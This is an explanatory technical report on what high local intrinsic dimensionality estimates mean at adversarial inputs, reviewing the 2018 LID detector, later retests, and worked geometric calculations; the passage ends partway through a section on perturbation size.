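# What a high local intrinsic dimension at a single input measures: extra dimensions, distance from the data manifold, or low density

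## What is a pointwise dimension estimate, and how can a high one be read?

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how many dimensions a dataset has near one point. Data-mining researchers developed it in the 2010s, largely to explain why searches for similar items are harder in some regions of a dataset than in others. Machine-learning researchers then began using high values as a warning sign. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) found much higher values at images altered to fool a classifier than at ordinary ones, and built a detector based on the difference. It is less clear what the high values measure. The data may vary in more directions around an altered image, but the image may also lie slightly away from the ordinary data, or in a region with few data points.

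### Data as points in space

We can treat a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels as a point in a space of 784 dimensions, where each coordinate is the brightness of one pixel. Each layer of a neural network also turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations, which are the input's coordinates in that layer's space. The number of coordinates is the ambient dimension, D.

Almost every point in such a space is an image of static, unlike any real photograph. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) states the manifold hypothesis, which is that high-dimensional data mostly lie on or around a lower-dimensional structure. This structure is called the data manifold. A manifold is a surface that looks flat at close range, as a rolled-up sheet of paper does. Its intrinsic dimension, m, is the number of independent directions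 in which one can move without leaving it. Photographs of a cup on a turntable trace out a one-dimensional loop, however many pixels the camera has.

Strictly, a dataset has no intrinsic dimension. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, point out that a one-dimensional curve can always pass through every point of a finite dataset, so only the region from which the data come has a dimension. The classical mathematical definitions give zero for any finite set. Every estimate is therefore an inference about the process that produced the sample, based on the spacing of its points.

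An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In an image, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Geometrically, the change is a short step away from a normal data point, and that step may leave the data manifold.

### From volume to growth rate

In a space of m dimensions the volume of a ball is proportional to the m-th power of its radius. Two balls with the same centre therefore satisfy

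V2/V1 = (r2/r1)^m, and so m = ln(V2/V1) / ln(r2/r1).

The radii and volumes of two balls are enough to calculate the dimension of the space. With data, one counts the points inside each ball instead of measuring its volume. For example, if 30 data points lie within distance 1 of an input and 240 lie within distance 2, the estimated dimension is ln(240/30) / ln(2/1) = 3.

Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, replaced the counts with probabilities. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the input, and compare the radii r and (1+ε)r:

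[ln F((1+ε)r) − ln F(r)] / ln(1+ε).

As ε shrinks, the top of this fraction approaches ε · r F'(r)/F(r) and the bottom approaches ε. What remains is the growth rate at radius r:

r F'(r) / F(r).

Let F(r) be the probability that a data point lies within distance r of the input. The growth rate of F is the percentage gain in probability for each one per cent gain in radius, and local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the limit of this rate as r goes to zero. If data fill an m-dimensional surface evenly around the input, then F(r) = c r^m for small r, and the growth rate is r · c m r^(m−1) / (c r^m) = m. The constant c depends on the density of the data, but it cancels, so density does not affect the LID in this case.

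This definition does not refer to directions. Houle shows that the same formula measures how poorly distance discriminates between neighbours. Where it is high, widening the search slightly brings in many new points. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Chelly, Houle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three sets of points in a flat plane, built so that F(r) equals r, r² and r⁴. The LID at the centre is 1, 2 and 4 respectively, though the plane has only two dimensions. A value of 4 is possible because the density can vary. In a disc of radius 1 with points spread evenly in every direction around the centre, F'(r) is the circumference 2πr times the density at that radius. F(r) = r⁴ therefore requires a density of 2r²/π (calculated here), which is zero at the centre and increases outwards.

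### The estimate from k neighbours

Nobody knows F for real data. What one has is a reference set, the data points among which to look for neighbours, and the distances r_1 ≤ r_2 ≤ … ≤ r_k from the input to its k nearest neighbours in that set. The usual estimate assumes that F follows a pure power law out to r_k. A neighbour within that radius then has distance r with probability density m r^(m−1) / r_k^m, and the logarithm of the probability of all k distances together is

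k ln m + m Σ ln(r_i/r_k) − Σ ln r_i.

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate,

LID estimate = −( (1/k) Σ ln(r_i/r_k) )^−1.

Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues derived the estimator for LID in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2015). They used extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually small or large observations, and noted that the result has the form of the Hill estimator, a standard tool for power laws.

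If the distances to five neighbours are 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0 (made-up values), dividing by the largest gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.75, 0.85 and 1. The logarithms of these ratios are −0.693, −0.511, −0.288, −0.163 and 0. Their average is −0.331, so the estimate is 1/0.331, or about 3.0. If the distances are instead 1.80, 1.85, 1.90, 1.95 and 2.00, the farthest neighbour is just as far away, but the other distances are much closer to 2.00. The average logarithm is then −0.052 and the estimate is 19.2. A high estimate means that the k distances are nearly equal in proportion, and anything that makes them so will raise it.

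Estimates from small samples are imprecise. Amsaleg and colleagues give the variance, for large k, as the square of the true LID divided by k, so the standard error is about 22% of the true LID at k = 20. The estimate also depends on the convention used. Binnie and colleagues give one version that divides by k−1 and another that divides by k−2 to remove bias in large samples. For the first set of five distances, these give 2.4 and 1.8 instead of 3.0 (calculated here). With k fixed, the choice rescales every estimate by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so it hardly affects a detector, but it does matter when the estimate is read as a count of directions.

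Binnie and colleagues sort estimators into three groups. Tangential methods fit a flat patch to the neighbours and count its dimensions. Parametric methods, which include the maximum-likelihood formula, use the way volumes, distances or angles depend on dimension. The third group relies on topological or metric properties of the whole point set. Parametric methods generally don't account for the surrounding space, so they can return values above the ambient dimension. According to *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), most existing estimators treat the manifold as flat near the data point. Binnie and colleagues also found that the settings that work best on the standard test manifolds are often overfitted to them, so good benchmark scores are weak evidence that an estimator will work well on a new dataset.

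### Nearest-neighbour distance and kernel density

Two plainer statistics compete with LID as signs that an input is unusual. The nearest-neighbour distance is r_k itself, the radius one must search to find k reference points. Outlier detection has used it for decades, and some authors prefer the mean of the k distances. Kernel density places a smooth bump on every reference point and averages their heights at the input. With Gaussian bumps, and up to a constant factor, it is

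K = (1/N) Σ exp(−d_j² / 2σ²),

where d_j is the distance to reference point j, N is the number of reference points, and σ, the bandwidth, sets how far each bump reaches. A low K means that few reference points lie within a bandwidth or so.

Both statistics track local density, the probability mass per unit of volume. On a manifold of dimension m, Binnie and colleagues relate density f to distance by k/(N−1) ≈ f V_m r_k^m, where V_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Once m is known, r_k gives the density. On a ten-dimensional surface, doubling r_k means a density 1,024 times lower (calculated here). *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) criticises standard outlier scores for comparing densities between neighbourhoods without allowing for differences in dimension.

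LID depends on the ratios between neighbour distances, not their size. Multiplying the five distances above by ten raises r_5 from 2 to 20 but leaves the estimate at 3.0. Conversely, Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which a normal and an adversarial point have the same number of neighbours (50), mean neighbour distance (0.19) and kernel density (0.92), but LID estimates of about 1.5 and 4.4. LID can therefore disagree with mean distance and density, but measuring how often it does so requires real inputs, not a constructed example.

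### Three readings of a high value

Suppose the estimate at some input is 40, while normal inputs to the same model give about 10. Read literally, this means the data around the input vary in about 40 directions. Ma and colleagues reason this way about adversarial examples, arguing that a perturbation can change every coordinate, so the region it reaches should have far more dimensions than the data manifold. If the literal reading is right, the input's neighbours should lie in many different directions from it, so methods that use angles as well as distances, such as the one in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), should also give a high estimate. The original estimate should settle near 40 as the reference set grows and the neighbours get closer. The neighbours need not be unusually far away.

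Alternatively, the manifold near the input has its usual ten dimensions, but the input lies off it, at a perpendicular distance h, called the offset. No point of the manifold is closer than h, so if h is large compared with the spacing of the data, all k distances are slightly larger than h and close together, as in the second set of made-up distances. Houle's list of distance transformations includes a simplified case in which adding a constant c to every distance x multiplies the growth rate by (x + c)/x. A perpendicular offset combines with distances along the surface by Pythagoras' theorem, so the factor is different, but the offset still raises the growth rate. If this reading is right, the estimate should rise with h and keep rising as the reference set grows, because the nearest neighbours get closer to the minimum distance. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*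 (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) gives this reading some support. It derives lower and upper bounds on the LID of a perturbed point and shows that both, especially the lower, rise with the size of the perturbation. But perturbation size is not quite the same as offset, since a large perturbation along the manifold has no offset.

The remaining possible explanation is that the input lies on the manifold but in a region where normal data are rare. Anderberg and colleagues cite evidence that outliers tend to have high LID. If low density fully explains a high estimate, the estimate should go with a large r_k and a low kernel density, and the gap in LID between adversarial and normal inputs should close when one compares inputs of equal density. But a uniformly lower density increases all the neighbour distances by the same factor, which cancels in the formula. Low density can therefore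 raise the estimate only in combination with something else, such as a density that rises steeply away from the input, as in the planar example with F(r) = r⁴.

These readings can all be partly true of the same input. An input far from the data manifold also has distant neighbours, so a large r_k alone doesn't show whether the input is off the manifold or in a region where data is sparse.

### The limit and the number

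Most of the trouble comes from the difference between LID and its estimate. Houle defines the growth rate only at radii where F is positive, and defines LID as the limit of that rate at radius zero, where the limit exists. *SupLID* (2025), which applies LID to unfamiliar objects in street scenes and similar images, also requires F(r) to be positive for every r above zero, which means that data must occur arbitrarily close to the input. If the input has an offset h from the manifold and all the data lie exactly on the manifold, F(r) is zero for every r below h. The growth rate at those radii is 0/0, so the input has no LID.

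The formula returns a number whether or not there is a limit for it to approximate, and the output doesn't show which is the case. The formula needs only the distances from the input to its k nearest neighbours in the reference set, which exist for any input. The one exception, which Chelly and colleagues note, is when all k distances are exactly equal. Every logarithm is then zero and the estimate is undefined, so their program increases k until the distances differ.

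Ma and colleagues say explicitly that LID is a theoretical quantity and that the formula only estimates it. Their argument for extra directions is about the theoretical value at an adversarial example, but their detector looks for neighbours only among normal examples. If normal data never come close to the adversarial example, the distances to them have no limiting growth rate to estimate.

Convergence theorems do not close this gap. Ong and colleagues prove that their estimator, which also uses ratios of neighbour distances, converges to the true dimension for any data density that stays between two positive bounds, and they cite a similar result for the maximum-likelihood estimate. Those theorems concern averages over points drawn from the manifold itself, so they do not cover an adversarial example, which someone has chosen rather than drawn that way.

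If noise gives real data a continuous, positive density in all D dimensions, then F(r) is positive at every input and approximately proportional to r^D at small enough radii. The limit therefore always exists, but LID equals D at every input, normal or adversarial (worked here), so the limit could not distinguish adversarial inputs from normal ones. Any difference in the estimates would have to come from the growth rate of F at the radii where the neighbours lie.

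Those radii affect the estimate even in simple cases. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Collider Events and Model-Independent Searches in 100 Dimensions* (2025) reports measurements on a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet in the shape of a spiral, using 100 samples of 10,000 points and several levels of noise. At large radii the whole roll counts as a single point. The measured dimension rises as the radius shrinks enough to resolve the roll's structure, and at very small radii there are too few points for the measurement to work. *LDReg* (2024) describes LID as reflecting the whole local distribution of distances "without distinguishing error", whereas the manifold picture would treat a departure from the sheet as error. An offset from the sheet and an extra direction therefore both affect the LID.

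## Why were high values at adversarial inputs read as extra dimensions?

Ma and colleagues gave a geometric argument for extra dimensions before they reported any measurements. Earlier studies had suggested that adversarial examples lie close to the data manifold but off it, in continuous regions where normal data almost never occur. In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues reported that adversarial examples work better against other models when they come from regions with more independent directions. Researchers therefore already thought of these regions as having many dimensions, and LID looked like a way to count them.

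### From a perturbation to a dimension

A normal image x on a data manifold S has a theoretical LID equal to the dimension of S. An attacker changes x slightly into x′, which the classifier gets wrong. x′ lies in a connected region whose points all fool the classifier in a similar way, and Ma and colleagues took the LID of x′ to be the dimension of this adversarial region. An attacker can usually change every coordinate, so the region can have as many dimensions as the whole space. This is usually far more than S has, so x′ should have a far higher LID than x.

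Ma and colleagues linked this theoretical value to the estimate by considering the neighbours of x′. Since x′ is close to S, some of its neighbours should lie on S. But they argued that if most of them did, x′ would probably not be adversarial, so the rest must come from other manifolds. Together the neighbours would span many more dimensions than any one manifold has, and the LID estimate would reflect this. In a talk on the paper, they called the move from S to the adversarial region a "dimensional escape".

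One problem is that the argument measures x and x′ differently. It uses the dimension of the surface on which data lie for x, but for x′ it uses the dimension of a region defined by the classifier's labels, whether or not any data lie there. Normal images have such regions too. If the classifier's scores vary continuously and one class scores strictly highest at x, that class also scores highest at every point within some small distance of x, in all D directions. The region that shares x's label therefore has D dimensions, like the region around x′ (worked here). If we use the data for both points instead, x has the dimension of S, and x′ may have no LID at all.

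The step about neighbours also has a gap, because points can span many directions without their number growing faster with distance. Suppose two flat sheets of data cross in three-dimensional space. Around a point on the line where they cross, the data spread in all three dimensions. But the number of points within distance r is proportional to r² on each sheet, so the total is too, and the LID is 2 (worked here). Mixing manifolds can change an LID estimate, but the change doesn't measure how many directions the neighbours span.

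Later papers have nevertheless kept the dimensional reading. *GradID* (2025), which detects adversarial examples from a model's gradients, treats intrinsic dimension as the fewest degrees of freedom needed to describe data locally, and cites the LID gap in hidden layers as a consistent finding. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) similarly summarise the 2018 result as showing that adversarial examples fall in regions that need more dimensions to describe.

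### How the 2018 detector worked

Ma and colleagues used three sets of small images, each with ten classes: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN). They trained a neural network to classify each set, discarded the test images it misclassified, and used 80% of the rest to train the detector and 20% to test it.

They divided these images into minibatches of 100 and made two copies of each image, one with an adversarial change and one with random noise of the same size. The noisy copies were controls, since a useful detector should not flag harmless noise. At each layer of the network, they measured the distances from each version's activations, including the original's, to those of the clean images in the minibatch. They put the k smallest distances for each version into the maximum-likelihood formula, with k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10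 and k = 30 for SVHN. They chose these values of k for the best average detection, and other values might estimate dimension more accurately.

This gave one LID estimate per layer. By the paper's count, the CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers, including the input, so each image became a list of 26 numbers. Logistic regression then found the weighted sum of those numbers that best separated adversarial copies from normal and noisy ones.

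They tested the detector on five attacks. FGM changes all pixels in a single step. BIM takes repeated smaller steps and stops at the first error (BIM-a) or after a fixed number of steps (BIM-b). JSMA changes selected pixels. Opt, the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The table gives the detector's AUC for each attack and the average size of the change to a CIFAR-10 image, measured as a straight-line distance with pixel values between 0 and 1.

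| Attack | MNIST AUC (%) | CIFAR-10 AUC (%) | SVHN AUC (%) | Mean change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 96.9 | 82.4 | 97.6 | 2.74 |
| BIM-a | 99.6 | 82.5 | 87.6 | 0.48 |
| BIM-b | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 3.39 |
| JSMA | 92.2 | 95.9 | 95.1 | 3.64 |
| Opt | 99.2 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 0.37 |

These results were strong for 2018, and better than a kernel-density detector's in every test. A detector trained only on FGM examples recognised the other four attacks on CIFAR-10, with AUCs from 82% to 93%. Ma and colleagues inferred that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties.

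The AUCs are weaker evidence about dimension than they look. They measure how well a weighted sum separates the groups, and the weights can be negative, so a detector can do well on inputs whose LID estimates are unusually low. In the same paper, a detector based on the network's uncertainty rather than LID reached an AUC of 97% for BIM-b on CIFAR-10 by picking up unusually low uncertainty. Earlier work had found that only 4% of BIM-b examples were more uncertain than normal images.

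The AUCs also don't clearly depend on how many coordinates the attack uses. The experiment code that Ma (2018) published in *lid adversarial subspace detection* lets JSMA change at most 10% of the pixel values, whereas FGM changes almost all of them. If the score rose because an attack used every coordinate, FGM should be easier to detect than JSMA. It was a few points easier on MNIST and SVHN, but 13 points harder on CIFAR-10.

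For the Opt attack, Ma and colleagues did show that the estimates themselves were higher. They plotted the estimates for 100 normal, 100 noisy and 100 adversarial CIFAR-10 images at the network's last layer, the softmax output, and the adversarial images scored clearly above the rest. They had rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, so the plot doesn't show the estimated number of dimensions.

The difference also depended heavily on the layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, adversarial examples were not distinguishable at the input or in the convolution and pooling layers. They became distinguishable in the dense layers near the end, and the gap was large only at the softmax output. The argument about changing every coordinate applies most directly to the input, which has 3,072 coordinates for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with ten at the softmax output.

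### Only clean images can be neighbours

Every neighbour is a clean image, so the method never samples the adversarial region whose dimension it is supposed to measure. The estimate at x′ describes how clean images are arranged around x′. If x′ stayed where it was, the estimate would be the same whatever the dimension of the adversarial region.

A detail of Ma's code helps explain the weak signal in early layers. For every input, the code drops the nearest clean image before applying the formula. For a normal image, that is the image itself, at distance zero. For an adversarial copy in pixel space, it is normally the original from which the copy was made. The copy and its original are then compared with almost the same set of other images, at almost the same distances. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.1 in a typical pixel value are 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, apart. If one of them moves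 at right angles to the line between them by 0.37, the average size of an Opt change, the distance grows by only about 0.2% (calculated here). The two estimates should therefore be nearly equal, whatever the dimension of the adversarial region.

The minibatches also undermine the claim that having neighbours from several manifolds distinguishes adversarial inputs from normal ones. A minibatch of 100 images from ten classes contains only about nine other images of a normal image's own class. At least about 11 of its neighbours must therefore come from other classes when k = 20, and about 21 when k = 30, the value used for SVHN. If each class has its own manifold, a normal image's neighbours come from at least two manifolds, and usually more.

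Ma and colleagues required a minibatch large enough for the neighbours to stay near the input. They acknowledged that the estimator is unstable on such small samples, but argued that training the detector more than made up for this. Raising the minibatch size to 1,000 improved the best AUC, which supports the method as a detector. But 20 neighbours from a minibatch of 100 are a fifth of the reference set, too large a share to form a local neighbourhood.

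The noisy copies fit the argument even less well. Random noise also changes every coordinate, and since most directions lead off a low-dimensional surface, it should take an image off the data manifold about as reliably as an attack does. Yet the noisy copies scored almost exactly the same as normal images at the softmax output. Plausibly, the network suppresses random noise but amplifies an adversarial change, so only the adversarial copy lands in an unusual place. But then the explanation would be where the image ends up after passing through the network, rather than the freedom to change every pixel.

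### What the formula gives at a softmax output

The softmax layer turns the network's scores into ten probabilities that add up to 1. When the network is confident, one probability is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, so the output lies near one of ten corners. Any two corners are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The outputs for images it confidently assigns to the same class therefore cluster tightly near one corner, and we can simplify by treating each cluster as almost a point. The following example, worked out for this report, uses a minibatch with exactly ten images of each class and k = 20.

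Suppose a normal, confidently classified image has 20 neighbours, nine at its own corner at distance 0.01 and 11 at distance 1.41. The logarithm of 0.01/1.41 is −4.95 for each of the nine, and the other 11 logarithms are zero. The average is therefore −2.23, and the estimate is 1/2.23, or about 0.45.

An adversarial image that has only just crossed into the wrong class, with a probability of 0.55 for the wrong class and 0.45 for the right one, lies between two corners. The ten images of the wrong class are at distance 0.45 × √2 = 0.64, and the ten of the right class are at 0.55 × √2 = 0.78. Half of the logarithms are about −0.20 and half are zero, so they average −0.10 and the estimate is about 10.

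The estimate of 10, more than 20 times the normal one, is high because the two clusters happen to be at similar distances. There are not ten directions here, since each cluster is practically a point and two points define a line, which has one dimension. Even the whole space of softmax outputs has only nine dimensions, because the ten probabilities must add up to 1.

The same calculation works for any split. If the wrong class has probability p and the right class has 1 − p, the two distances have the ratio (1 − p)/p, and the estimate is

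2 / ln(p/(1 − p)).

The denominator is the wrong class's score minus the right class's score, both taken just before the softmax. The estimate is 50 when p = 0.51 and 0.9 when p = 0.9. In this example, the LID estimate measures how close the two scores are.

An adversarial image that the network confidently places in the wrong class gets a very different estimate of 0.40, slightly below the normal value. It has ten neighbours at distance 0.01 and ten at 1.41. Because it lies in a cluster of ordinary images, its distances to its neighbours don't mark it as unusual.

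The published code's habit of dropping the nearest clean image changes the figures:

| Input | Distances to 20 clean images | Estimate | Estimate with the nearest image dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and confident | 9 at 0.01, 11 at 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 (the image itself is the one dropped) |
| Split 0.55/0.45 | 10 at 0.64, 10 at 0.78 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Confidently wrong | 10 at 0.01, 10 at 1.41 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

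The split image's score falls to 1.9, still about four times the normal score, because only 19 images remain in its two clusters and the twentieth neighbour comes from a third class, at distance 1.23. Real minibatches rarely have exactly ten images per class. In about half of them, the two classes would have enough images to supply all 20 neighbours, which would bring the estimate back to around 10. The confidently wrong image now gets exactly the normal score.

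This example fits the plot of Opt examples well. Ma's code runs Opt at a confidence setting of zero, which requires only that the model favor the wrong class, so the results should lie close to an even split between the two classes. The test used only correctly classified normal images, which excluded many of the naturally ambiguous ones that should also score high. BIM-a also stops at the first error, but its fixed-size steps can overshoot by varying amounts, which may be why its AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 82.5%.

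The softmax example fits BIM-b less well. Ma and colleagues say that BIM-b probably goes well beyond the classification boundary, so its examples should look normal at the softmax output, yet the AUC was 99.8%. The detector must have distinguished them at some other layer or by distinctively low softmax estimates. A detector trained on FGM still had an AUC of 91.6% on BIM-b, which suggests that at least part of the signal had the same sign for both attacks. The softmax example shows how a high estimate can arise at one layer without extra dimensions, but it doesn't explain all of the detector's results.

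### What happened as the wrong answers became more confident

Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who tried to cause an error while keeping the LID estimates low. The attacks failed at least 95.7% of the time, which led Ma and colleagues to conclude that it is hard to produce adversarial examples in regions of low dimension. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, soon reported results that did not fit this conclusion. They used the same networks and type of detector, but varied how confident the network was in its wrong answer. They trained a new detector for each attack and confidence setting, so each detector was tested on the kind of adversarial example it had been trained on.

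These are their results for C&W, the attack that Ma and colleagues called Opt:

| Confidence setting | CIFAR-10 AUC (%) | CIFAR-10 detection rate (%) | MNIST AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| 10 | 93.9 | 65.4 | 86.0 |
| 20 | 83.2 | 43.2 | 78.6 |
| 30 | 82.9 | 43.3 | 77.8 |
| 40 | 82.9 | 40.4 | 81.9 |

The drop on CIFAR-10 is hard to explain if high values reflect extra dimensions. A more confident wrong answer generally takes a larger change to the image, so if the score rose as the image moved off the data manifold, detection should have become easier. The bounds of Weerasinghe and colleagues lead to the same expectation, because they rise with the size of the perturbation. In the softmax example, the drop is expected, because a confident wrong answer moves the output from the gap between two clusters into one of them.

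The drop was smaller, though, than the softmax example predicts. The confidence setting is the required lead of the wrong class in the scores before the softmax. A lead of 10 makes the wrong class about 22,000 times as probable as the next most probable class (calculated here), which already puts the softmax output very near a corner. If detection had relied on the softmax layer alone, it would have failed at a setting of 10. But the AUC was still 94% there, and it levelled off at 83%, well above chance, so the other layers must have contributed a good deal.

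Lu and colleagues also tested EAD, a related attack that measures the size of a change differently. On CIFAR-10, the detection AUC for one version was only 82% at confidence zero, rose to 92% at 10, and fell back to 83% at 30, so confidence alone doesn't determine how detectable an example is. On MNIST, Lu and colleagues reported an AUC for C&W at confidence zero that was ten points lower than the one Ma and colleagues had published for Opt.

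They then trained detectors on a mixture of all five confidence settings. Although this provided five times as many adversarial examples, the AUC for zero-confidence C&W examples on CIFAR-10 fell from 99% to 84%. This would make sense if near-boundary and confident examples differed from normal images in different ways, perhaps with estimates above normal in one case and below it in the other. A single weighted sum can't flag both high and low values of the same estimate.

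Their last experiment used adversarial examples made for one network to test the detector on another. Some of the low detection rates mean little because the examples rarely fooled the second network. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 1% of C&W examples at confidence zero, but the second network classified 96% of those images correctly. The MNIST result at confidence 40 is more informative because the C&W examples fooled the second network about 95% of the time, and the detector caught 36% of them.

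### Later tests of the same detector

Ma and colleagues responded in an extra slide in their talk. They had retrained their networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations within a network to a standard mean and spread. On CIFAR-10, the AUC for Opt was now 98.8% at confidence zero and 98.5% at 40, and EAD showed no real drop either. So the failure that Lu and colleagues found does not occur with all high-confidence examples. Since the softmax output should be nearly useless at a setting of 40, the information presumably came from earlier layers, but the slide shows only overall results, so we can't tell whether the estimates there were high or low.

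*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, retested eight detectors on the same networks and found a different pattern again. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector caught 64.5% of zero-confidence C&W examples. It caught 44.6% of high-confidence examples when each pixel could change by at most 8 on a scale of 255, and 65.5% when the limit was 16. It did best against BIM and PGD, a similar attack, at a limit of 16, where it caught about 99% and flagged fewer than 1% of clean images. The review concluded that the detector is ineffective when perturbations are very small. That conflicts with the 2018 result for Opt, which made the smallest changes in that test, although the review used a version of C&W that limits the largest change to any pixel.

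The review also found that the detection rate at a limit of 16 fell from 98.6% to 1.3% when the researchers made the BIM examples on a nearly identical substitute network. The rate covers only examples that fooled the classifier, so both sets caused errors in the same network, and both had undergone the same kind of change within the same limit. An attack that can use every coordinate should reach a high-dimensional region in either case, but the detector caught almost none of the examples made on the substitute. The detector had apparently learned where one particular set of examples ends up in the classifier's layers.

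The review also tested the LID detector on Tiny-ImageNet, where it caught none of the zero-confidence C&W examples. The review attributes this to the high dimension of the data, but the number of classes could also explain it. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so if the retest kept minibatches of 100, a normal image would usually share its minibatch with at most one other image from its class. It would then lack the close neighbours that keep a normal image's score low in the ten-class example (worked here).

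### When altered inputs supply the neighbours

The estimate measures something different when the reference set includes altered inputs. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues studied WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, two networks that turn a speech recording into a long sequence of activation vectors. They altered 918 recordings in several ways and pooled the vectors for each type and strength of alteration, which gave 230,000 to 460,000 vectors per pool. They looked for neighbours only within the same pool, so each adversarial vector was compared with other adversarial vectors, and a high estimate could reflect real variation among them.

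With k = 50 and a perturbation as strong as the speech itself, two kinds of attack raised WavLM's average estimate of local intrinsic dimension (LID) by 12.4 and 11.3 compared with clean speech. Harmless sounds of the same strength also raised it, by 4.9 for a second speaker and 3.0 for the babble of a crowd. In wav2vec 2.0, the attacks added about 9.6 each, a second speaker 5.2 and babble 5.9. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues therefore warn against treating a high LID as unique to attacks. They interpret it as a sign of less compact or more complex neighbourhoods, and say that it does not directly measure the dimension of the manifold as a whole.

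The layer pattern was the reverse of the one from 2018. The attacks stood out most in the early layers, where Ma and colleagues had found almost nothing. The two experiments used different types of data, networks and attacks, so the reference set may not fully explain the reversal. But an early-layer difference that comes from variation among altered inputs could show up in the speech experiment, but a detector that takes all its neighbours from clean images would miss it.

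## How much does distance from the manifold raise the estimate?

When every neighbour is a clean input, the LID estimate depends only on the neighbours' distances from the input under test. Moving that input off the data manifold changes these distances, and in a simple case we can calculate by how much.

### A point above a flat patch

Suppose the reference data fill a flat m-dimensional patch evenly, and an input sits at height h above the patch, well away from its edges. Call the point directly below the input its foot. By Pythagoras, a data point at distance ρ from the foot is at distance √(ρ² + h²) from the input. The data within distance r of the input are therefore those within √(r² − h²) of the foot, so

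F(r) = c (r² − h²)^(m/2) for r > h, and F(r) = 0 for r ≤ h.

Differentiating gives the growth rate at radius r (worked here):

r F'(r)/F(r) = m r²/(r² − h²) = m (1 + h²/s²).

Here s = √(r² − h²) is the radius of the neighbourhood measured within the patch. The effect of the offset h depends only on (h/s)², so small offsets have very little effect. An offset of s/10 raises the growth rate by 1%. In Houle's simplified case, which adds a constant to every distance, a constant one-tenth as large as the distance would raise the growth rate by 10%.

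The LID estimate combines the growth rates at all radii up to r_k. When k is large, the average of ln(r_k/r_i) approaches the integral of F(r)/F(r_k) · dr/r from h to r_k. Let s now be the in-patch radius at r_k, and substitute u = (r² − h²)/s². The estimate then approaches

2 / ∫₀¹ u^(m/2) / (h²/s² + u) du.

If h = 0, the integral is 2/m and the estimate is m, as it should be. For a ten-dimensional patch, the formula gives these values (worked here):

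| Offset h | Growth rate at r_k | LID estimate | r_k, compared with its value at h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| s/10 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 1.005 |
| s/2 | 12.5 | 13 | 1.12 |
| s | 20 | 22 | 1.41 |
| 2s | 50 | 58 | 2.24 |
| 3s | 100 | 118 | 3.16 |

The estimate is a little higher than the growth rate at r_k because the growth rate is higher at shorter radii. When h is at least s, the estimate for m = 10 is close to 12h²/s² + 10.3.

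The patch and the input together fit into 11 dimensions, but the estimate is 118, more than ten times that number. Similarly, a point at a height of 3s above a flat sheet in three-dimensional space gets an estimate of about 39. An offset in a single extra direction can therefore raise the estimate above the ambient dimension.

In the earlier example, the estimate was 40 for an unusual input and about 10 for normal inputs. An offset of about 1.6s would explain this difference without any extra dimensions, but it would also make the k-th neighbour nearly twice as far away as it is for a normal input. An offset large enough to raise the estimate a lot also noticeably increases the plain nearest-neighbour distance.

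### Adding more data

With k fixed, a larger reference set brings the neighbours closer to the foot. On an m-dimensional patch, s shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m), where N is the number of reference points. The offset h doesn't change, so h/s grows without limit, and the estimate grows roughly as N^(2/m). For a point on the patch, the estimate stays at m however much data we add.

The estimate diverges slowly when m is large. On a ten-dimensional patch, halving s takes about 1,000 times as much data. If h equals s initially, halving s raises the estimate from 22 to 58, and another 1,000-fold increase in data raises it to about 200. On a 30-dimensional patch, halving s takes about a billion times as much data.

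Ma and colleagues got a higher AUC by enlarging their minibatches from 100 to 1,000 images. This improvement more likely comes from the lower random error of an estimate based on ten times as many neighbours than from the predicted effect. They tested values of k from 10% to 90% of the minibatch at both sizes, and since s depends on the ratio k/N, it covered about the same range both times.

### How far do attacks move an image?

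Whether offsets explain high estimates in practice depends on the size of h relative to the spacing of real data. For CIFAR-10, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) treats changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value as representative of imperceptible perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if every one changes by the full amount, the image moves a Euclidean distance of

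(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74,

with pixel values between 0 and 1. This is the largest offset that such an attack can produce.

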